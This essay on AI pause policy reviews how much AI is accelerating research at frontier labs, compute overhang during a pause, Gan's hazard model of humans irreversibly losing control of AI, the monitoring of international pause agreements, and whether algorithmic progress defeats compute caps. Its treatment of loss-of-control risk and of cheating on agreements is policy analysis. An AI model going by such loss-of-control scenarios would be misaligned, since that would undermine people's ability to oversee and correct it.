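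### What AI does inside the companies

The figures for code are the most impressive, but they are also the least informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers also can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so reviewing has become a bottleneck. If writing code takes half the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast.

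The length of the tasks that models can complete is better evidence of whether they could automate research. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. If the length keeps doubling every three to four months, as it has recently, then by about mid-2028 models could complete projects that take a person months. But succeeding half the time isn't enough for most jobs, and real research rarely comes with instructions as clear as a test's.

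#### How much faster the research goes

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. In informal polls in October, users of the company's strongest internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive.

There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In METR's early 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools had sped them up. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. They may also count work they would never have done without AI. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. Timing programmers has also become harder because many now run several agents at once, a problem that METR's *February 2026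 progress report* (2026) discusses.

The best evidence on the pace of research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

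That conclusion could be wrong in several ways. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest at those. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable methods, and is 1.4 times when the data include every company's models. Progress can also accelerate without AI helping with the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Finally, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

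METR's result surprised people who had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

It also bears on a disagreement about how much faster individual researchers must work to speed up the whole field. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that a fivefold gain would be enough. If AI has now nearly doubled the pace, Anthropic's figure was probably much too high, since employees who use its strongest model claim an average gain of only about 12 times.

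#### How close AI is to doing all of it

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is the closest public measure of full automation, but it depends on how Anthropic defines a piece of work. The last quarter of the work may also be far harder to automate than the first.

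Claude has already run one open-ended research project almost alone. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

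AI models are still weak at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

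OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour in its research organisation. The company says that it has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and that it is making strong progress towards a full AI researcher by March 2028. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

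### A timeline with invented numbers

A pause can arrive too late even if layoffs come before AI research is automated, because voters and governments need time to respond. The table shows four cases with invented numbers, counted in months from January 2027. "Ready bill" means campaigners have already drafted a law and found enough votes for it.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption | Fast adoption, ready bill | Slow adoption, harder research |
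| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model can do many office jobs | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Delay before employers adopt it widely | 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Mass unemployment | Month 30 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| Delay before voters demand a halt | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Delay before a law takes effect | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
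| Pause begins | Month 48 | Month 30 | Month 21 | Month 48 |
| A model can do all AI research | Month 22 | Month 22 | Month 22 | Month 58 |
| Delay before the laboratory relies on it | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Research fully automated | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 60 |
| The pause comes | 24 months late | 6 months late | 3 months early | 12 months early |

In the first three cases, research is fully automated 18 months after the first model that can do many office jobs. The pause comes in time only if the three delays on the way to a law total less than 18 months. When adoption takes 24 months, they total 42. When adoption takes six months, mass unemployment arrives a year before automated research, but the pause still comes six months late. For the pause to come in time, the law must also come faster.

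The last case keeps all the political delays but makes AI research much harder to automate. The pause then comes a year early, even though employers take two years to adopt the model. A three-year difference in when AI research is automated matters more than any of the political delays, and forecasters know little about when that will happen.

Voters could also react before they lose their jobs. If adoption were slow, they would have to demand a halt by month 12 for the law to take effect as research became fully automated. That is 18 months before mass unemployment, so fear of layoffs would have to prompt the demand, because the layoffs themselves would come too late.

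How much is lost by delaying a pause depends on how fast progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that progress would be about one and a half times as fast six months after full automation, and a pause at that point would still prevent most of the acceleration. After about 19 months their equation gives an infinite rate of progress, so it no longer describes anything real. A pause that came two years late would apply to AI systems that nobody can now predict.

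Passing a law may take more than twelve months. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still a bill in August 2026, when *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) listed it among current proposals. An executive order can be much quicker. The governors of New York and Texas halted data centre permits without waiting for a new law, and a president could probably restrict frontier companies in a similar way, at least until a court blocked the order.

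### What late 2026 suggests about the order

AI has sped up research before causing mass unemployment. Anthropic's research pace had roughly doubled by October, while the American unemployment rate had fallen over the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

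The order is less certain for full automation. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extrapolates from Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts assume that the last and hardest tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during its investigation and isn't confident. It also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though METR thinks development could speed up further by default. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

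If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028, unemployment would have to rise by Hall's two percentage points within about 15 months to come before automated AI research, and even that would leave no time to pass a law. Unemployment can rise that fast in a severe recession, but people could then blame the recession, and Hall's backlash requires them to blame AI. Job losses will therefore probably come too late to trigger a pause unless AI research proves much harder to automate than the companies expect, or voters act on fear before the layoffs.

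Better data could settle much of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could start to track, including the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, how much compute goes to AI agents, and how research spending is split between people and machines. If AI were replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to chips, and progress should continue with fewer people. It also suggests randomised trials that compare teams with and without AI, which would be far better evidence than asking employees how productive they feel.

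The main employment indicator is the delay between a model passing a realistic test of office work and a fall in the number of people who do that work. Nobody can measure this delay yet because models still fail tests like Epoch AI's. If employment in an occupation fell within months of a model passing, the fast-adoption cases in the table would look more realistic.

Some of the decisive evidence on the automation of AI research already exists, but the public can't see it. METR found that Anthropic's published risk report understated the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show competitors how to go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require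 companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. Officials might then learn about a dangerous speed-up while unemployment was still low.

They could also make that speed-up the trigger. Fist and colleagues want the government to set thresholds for automated research in advance and to push any company that crosses one to move people and compute towards safety work and the spread of existing AI. That is closer to pacing than to a pause, but a stricter law could use the same thresholds to halt development. Choosing what to measure is difficult. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that more concrete limits track the danger less closely. For example, a limit on AI-written code would be easy to enforce, but Anthropic would have crossed almost any such limit long before its research sped up enough to worry METR.

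## What happens to the stock of computing power during a pause

Opponents of a pause often cite compute overhang, the jump in capability that chips bought during the pause could allow once it ends. The size of that jump depends on what the pause stops besides training.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a company trains its best model on 100,000 chips, and a law then bans further frontier training for two years. The company keeps buying chips because customers still use its existing models. If its stock doubles every six months, it grows to four times its original size after one year and 16 times after two. When the ban ends, the company can use 1.6 million chips for its next training run.

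Without the pause, the company would have owned the same 1.6 million chips on the same date. But it would also have trained models on 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 chips, and people could have found problems with each one before the next arrived. The pause removes those intermediate models, so the danger comes from the size of the jump. Lawmakers could restore the intermediate steps by raising the legal limit gradually after the pause, though companies with spare chips would lobby to skip them.

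### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts total sales of AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, more than half of them sold in 2025. This count includes chips not yet running in a data centre and chips that have worn out. A chip probably lasts between three and six years.

The world's stock of computing power is growing more slowly than the six-month doubling implies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, as of November 2026. At that rate it doubles in just under nine months, so the stock would be 2.6 times its starting size after a one-year pause, rather than four times, and about 6.8 times after a two-year pause, rather than 16.

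Some frontier companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, more than a fourfold increase. A doubling time of six months is therefore reasonable for a leading company over a short period, but no company can grow faster than the whole industry indefinitely.

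A single training run also can't easily use chips scattered around the world. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site by then, the top cluster will have become about two and a half times as powerful in a little over a year.

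### What else has to stop

The table shows how the stock would change under four assumptions about chip sales. It starts with 100 chips and assumes that each lasts exactly four years. Because sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, 61 of the chips are less than a year old, 25 are in their second year, 10 in their third and 4 in their fourth.

| Chip sales during the pause | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
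| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep growing 2.5 times a year | 249 | 620 | 1,548 | 3,870 |
| Stay at last year's level | 157 | 208 | 244 | 244 |
| Fall by 90% | 102 | 98 | 79 | 24 |
| Stop completely | 96 | 86 | 61 | 0 |

The top row shows the effect of a ban on training alone if investors expected it to end soon, and the bottom row shows the effect of a halt to chip production. A production halt lasting several years would leave the industry with less compute than it started with, although in reality the last chips would not all fail on the same day.

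A halt to data centre construction would fall somewhere between the two. If a government stopped only new permits, companies could keep filling the sites already under construction, and the stock would follow the top row at first. If it stopped all construction immediately, new chips would have to go into existing buildings or abroad.

The third row shows what could happen if a pause frightened investors away, as wolajacy fears. Sales drop from 61 chips a year to about 6. In the first year 6 chips arrive and 4 wear out, which leaves 102. In the second year 6 arrive and 10 wear out, which leaves 98, so a two-year pause would end with no overhang. The stock then shrinks quickly as chips from the boom wear out, 25 in the third year and 61 in the fourth. If chips lasted six years, this fall would come two years later.

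A withdrawal of financing is plausible because the AI boom increasingly depends on outside money. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026, those companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If lenders stopped financing them, the companies would have to cut their orders.

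Investors would have to lose most of their confidence to prevent an overhang. If they merely stopped increasing their spending, sales would stay at last year's level and the stock of computing power would still double in two years.

### Gan's model of a laboratory that waits

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a laboratory could do with the chips that accumulate while it waits. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The model has four main parts:

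- **Compute** doubles every six months, whether or not the laboratory pauses. At full speed, the laboratory spends 50% of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.
- **Capability**, written *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months at full speed. Quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed, and better models speed it up further. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half takes three.
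- **Safety knowledge**, written *S*, builds up through research and protects every later model. A month of safety research at the usual 5% removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the laboratory moved all its compute to safety research, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.
- **Hazard** is the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it already.

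Gan calculates the hazard as:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates for as long as the laboratory holds that model. The other term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. It depends on how much capability the laboratory gains, not on how long that takes. Gan compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day at high altitude exposes climbers to cold and thin air, and each stretch of climbing carries the risk of a fall.

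If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the full-speed scenario *H* is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. A laboratory that merely slows down spends longer with each model, which adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. It gains only if it uses the time to learn about safety or acquire more chips.

Chips accumulated during a pause let a laboratory carry out its original research later with a smaller share of its stock, which Gan calls the replay identity. Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 chips and would use 50 for capability research. If it waits a year, it has 400 chips, and the 50 it needs are one eighth of its stock instead of half. The stock and the number of chips needed keep growing at the same rate, so one eighth is enough at every later stage. The laboratory can reach every milestone exactly a year late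 and use the other seven eighths for something else.

If the laboratory's compute grew at the slower rate that Epoch AI reports for the world's stock, the laboratory would need about a fifth of it instead of an eighth. If investors withdrew and the stock stopped growing, the laboratory would still need half, and waiting would not free any compute. The spare compute therefore comes from the same growth in chips that creates the overhang.

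### Early and late pauses

Gan first assumes that safety research achieves nothing, which removes the most obvious benefit of a pause. The laboratory pauses for 12 months, then returns to spending half its compute on capability research, so it uses the extra chips to go faster. It passes through the later capability levels sooner than it would have at full speed and spends less time holding very dangerous models.

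A pause at the beginning adds 0.028 to *H*, because the laboratory spends an extra year with a fairly weak model. The faster development afterwards subtracts 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

If the laboratory pauses later, the pause reduces the risk afterwards by roughly the same amount, but the laboratory has to hold a more dangerous model while it waits. If a year-long pause starts at month 12.8, the risk it adds during the wait equals the risk it removes afterwards. A year-long pause that starts later than that raises the overall risk.

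This makes slow political triggers look worse. Gan counts time from when AI fully automates software engineering, which may well happen before mass unemployment. If voters and Congress took more than about a year from that point to impose a pause, the pause could do harm unless the laboratory used it to make AI safer.

If safety research is effective, a pause can start later and still lower the risk. In a simpler version of the model, where development after the pause takes as long as it would have without one, a short pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 16.7 and the laboratory moves its research compute to safety. If the laboratory instead gives both its research and safety compute to customers, the pause has to start before month 14.8. A pause at the start is still best in Gan's main scenario.

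Delaying a pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early discoveries go out of date. When Gan assumes that the productivity of safety research triples and half of early knowledge is lost over the period, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. A pause starting then reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, while an immediate pause reduces it to 30%.

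### The risks and the price

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both the hazard and the delay. The hazard would be capped at about 1.6% a month for each of three frontier companies, and no milestone would arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival country overtake.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If the laboratory did nothing but safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. Development may take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's central figure, 30 months would be too short, and no policy could keep both promises.

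Gan finds a policy that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the central figure. Under this policy, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its normal development path with an eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. The table compares this with cheaper versions, and its last two columns show how much of the value of AI services customers would lose.

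| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Services lost over 2 years | Services lost over 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | Central figure | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare compute on safety | 69% of central figure | 8% | All | 13% |
| The same | Central figure | 2% | All | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then development with 5% of compute on safety | Central figure | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
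| 7.5 months of safety research, then development with 40% of compute on safety | Central figure | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The five-year costs look small because AI services become far more valuable once the strongest model exists. But the short-term costs are severe. Customers get no AI services for 30 months under the strictest policy, and for seven and a half months under even the least costly one, though most people who call for a pause want existing models to stay in use. A company with no customers would also struggle to pay for the chips that Gan assumes will keep arriving.

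A more limited pause avoids this problem. If the laboratory keeps serving customers as before and switches only its capability compute to safety research for a year, the probability of catastrophe falls to about 20%.

All these percentages follow from judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project chose the 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month deadline for a worked example. Gan calculated the 8.3% of danger removed each month from the project's guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan also assumed the six-month doubling and the equal split between state and step hazard. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI.

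Some results depend heavily on these choices. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the break-even date moves from month 12.8 to month 30, and the strictest policy reduces five-year services by 43% instead of 13%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, far below Gan's 75%. The model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting how many lives a pause would save.

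### Whether a fast restart adds danger

Gan's result that an early pause helps even when safety research fails depends on the disputable assumption that step hazard is proportional to the speed of development. Under this assumption, a laboratory that develops twice as fast faces twice the danger each month for half as long, so the total danger is the same. Overhang that speeds up development after a pause is then harmless, or even helpful. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly danger, the same progress would carry twice the total step hazard.

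*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states this condition for technology in general. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that running dangerous experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. If the hazard does rise that fast, faster growth adds risk. Gan applies the point to the rush after a pause and accepts that it could reverse the result.

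In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start raises the risk of catastrophe if step hazard grows with the square of speed. Gan does not publish this case, but the model's formulas give an extra 0.287 of step hazard after the pause. That is more than the 0.173 by which the pause would otherwise reduce hazard overall, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78% instead of falling to 70%.

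In April 2026, Anthropic was already producing training environments faster than it could check them, which gives some reason to think that the danger of AI development rises faster than its speed. When staff are already struggling to check their work, doubling the pace probably more than doubles what they miss.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's wider argument also counts against a very long pause. If dangerous technology already exists, standing still is risky, and further development can reduce the danger by producing protective technology sooner and by making people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. But their argument is about technology as a whole, and a society could pause frontier AI while still developing vaccines or better computer security.

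Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more opposed to delay. He considers only the interests of people alive now, most of whom will die of ageing or disease without major medical advances. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang as one way this could happen.

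Gan and Bostrom disagree less about timing than they seem to. Gan's month zero comes after AI has fully automated software engineering, so even an early pause in Gan's model would come late in the history of AI. Bostrom's argument is a stronger objection to a pause that begins today and lasts for decades. It also depends on an ethical choice, because someone who counts future generations will accept a longer delay to avoid extinction.

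The AI Futures Project also warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress when the agreement ends. But a government that can enforce a pause can probably also limit the speed of the restart. Gan's replay does this by holding capability research to an eighth of the laboratory's compute. A company facing competitors would have little reason to choose such a limit, so the law that ended the pause would have to require it.

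### What to do with the spare chips

If a pause barred companies from using their new chips for frontier training, they could still earn money from those chips by serving more customers. A guest on a podcast that Tom Reed wrote up describes a "product overhang" in which people have barely begun to use existing models and could spend years learning to use them better.

Using chips to serve customers during a pause would not remove the compute overhang, because a company can answer customers' questions on a chip one day and train a model on it the next. Switching would be more expensive if customers had come to rely on the service, but a company that expected to win the race to superintelligence might still do it. The inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday propose would be a better safeguard.

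Using compute for safety research during a pause reduces the danger more than using it to serve customers, because the knowledge remains after companies return their chips to training. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points if the laboratory uses all its compute to serve customers, and by 55 points if it moves its research compute to safety.

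The second kind of pause would be harder for inspectors to police. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable, so a company could continue capability research and call it safety work. Gan tests a version of the model in which a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. The benefit of the pause falls only from 55 points to 49, but this assumes that the company is honest about the other four fifths.

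Growing stocks of chips also make it easier to cheat on an agreement between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that both pause, with one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years of chip production, it would need less than six months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. The countries then have to spend more on monitoring, and in the model's example the agreement stops being worth that cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

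These figures are as hypothetical as those in Gan's other paper, but the conflict they illustrate is real. If chip production stopped during the pause, the time needed for a secret advance would no longer shrink and there would be no overhang, but laboratories would also lose the extra compute that could make the pause useful for safety research.

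## Whether better algorithms would undo a limit on computing power

How long a legal limit on training compute can hold out against better methods depends on two numbers. *R* is the compute a dangerous model would need on the day the ban starts, divided by the compute the law permits. *g* is the factor by which that need falls each year. After *t* years the model needs R/gᵗ times the limit, and the ban fails when this figure reaches 1:

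t = ln R / ln g

Suppose lawmakers set the limit at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of Grok 4's training run, and training a dangerous model would take a hundred times as many. The limit would then prevent that training for about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2 years if it is 10 and 1.1 years if it is 60. The table gives other cases.

| Compute a dangerous model needs at the start | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
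| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times the limit | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 5,000 times | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

The last row shows a limit of 10²⁵ operations instead, which is fifty times stricter and adds about three and a half years at the slowest rate and less than one year at the fastest. Lawmakers would also have to guess *R*, because nobody can say how much compute a dangerous model takes until someone has trained one.

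### Where the estimates of 3 to 60 come from

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of *g* range from 3 to 60. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only the pre-training of language models between 2012 and 2023. In February 2026 Ho raised his best guess to 10, counting post-training as well, and gave an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50 (Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*). The estimate of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

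Scher took a series of scores on a benchmark index and, for each, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. Scher then calculated the factor by which the compute needed for each score fell per year. The weighted average of these factors was about 60 and the median was 16. The top of Barnett's range is that weighted average, which is three times Scher's own overall guess of 20.

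The data are too thin to settle the matter. Scher's factors for single scores run from about 2 to 30,000. The 30,000 comes from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Ho and other colleagues used the same direct method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They called the method quite unreliable. Even the 2024 estimate of 3 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data, so it doesn't rule out Scher's figure.

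Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that 3 is too low for what Scher was measuring, which is how fast developers catch up with an existing model.

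Catching up is easier than leading because the follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But if a ban stops everyone from training a dangerous model, developers will have no such model to learn from. Scher's figures are therefore a better guide to how quickly others could catch up with a country that broke the ban. If everyone obeys the ban, the lower part of the range is more realistic.

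### Whether progress would continue at that rate

All these estimates come from years in which companies were also buying far more chips. If new methods depend on that growth, they will arrive more slowly once a government restricts compute.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, and worked out from the original papers how much compute the experiments behind them took. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a ten-millionth of the operations in Grok 4's training run. A quarter of the improvements took hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

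Barnett then asked which improvements a cap on research compute would have prevented. Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have prevented only about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Half of the improvements may account for more or less than half of the progress, though, because Barnett didn't measure how much each one helped. The papers also leave out failed experiments, and often the large tests a company runs before it trusts a new method. On the other hand, researchers working under a cap would waste less computing power.

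The compute used to develop each algorithmic improvement has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical improvement will take about 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level would slow algorithmic progress more than it would have in the past.

#### Methods that only pay off at scale

The transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, but its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls methods like this compute-dependent and methods that help about equally at every size compute-independent. It measures a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance without the method divided by the compute needed with it.

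Estimates from published results put the gain at 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Both are compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

They also trained small models with and without some of these methods. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5 in a model with about 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 1.8 in one with about 110 million. Sparse attention, a compute-dependent method, scored 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it wasted compute, and 0.96 in the larger.

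Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits could slow progress but not stop it. That conclusion rests on a distinction between algorithmic gains that depend on scale and gains that don't, which their experiments support only modestly. One gain treated as independent of scale halved when the model doubled in size, and sparse attention never produced a gain. Both models tested were also thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

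*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case that scale matters. It starts from an estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, it could account for less than a 100-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the gain it could explain at large scale. The benefits of both changes grew as companies used more compute.

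A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms improved only that fast once training runs stopped growing, the limit in the first example would last about 11 years instead of four.

Better algorithms would probably weaken a limit on computing power more than the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Their experiments used up to about 10¹⁸ operations, and they extrapolated to 10²³. They also left out post-training, and Ho points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. And if researchers discovered another method like the transformer during a ban, a company training at the legal limit would immediately get the benefit the method brings at large scale.

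#### If research depends on compute for experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a much tighter link between computing power and better algorithms. They use the same equation as Chan and colleagues, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, but *E* stands for the compute used in experiments rather than for research labour. In the long run, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to the growth rate of that compute. If compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that models can complete also grows half as fast.

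They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the past trend suggests.

Freezing the compute used for experiments would limit efficiency gains more than slowing its growth would. Under a freeze, if β were 1, close to the average that Chan and colleagues found, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. If efficiency had been tripling each year before the freeze, training would be 2.1 times as efficient after one year and 3.2 times after two. A hundredfold gain would take 90 years, or 43 if efficiency had been growing tenfold a year.

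Those figures show how much depends on the assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. The assumption rules out rapid progress from research labour alone, whether people or AI systems do the work. Their experiments with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models test only a different part of the theory, that task length rises steadily with training compute.

Barnett expects much of the research to continue under a tight cap on compute, while Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that it would nearly stop. The growth in compute used for each improvement is consistent with both views. Researchers may need 2.5 times as much each year because the easy ideas are gone, or they may simply be using the chips they have. Statistical work hasn't resolved this, since the two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) produce opposite results.

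The closest thing to a direct test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* summarises a METR study, which found that contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Training therefore became about 6.5 times faster each year on the same hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that research stops when computing power stops growing. Frontier training would probably improve more slowly under a freeze, because the contest rewards tricks that suit one small model and one kind of chip, and contestants could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more compute.

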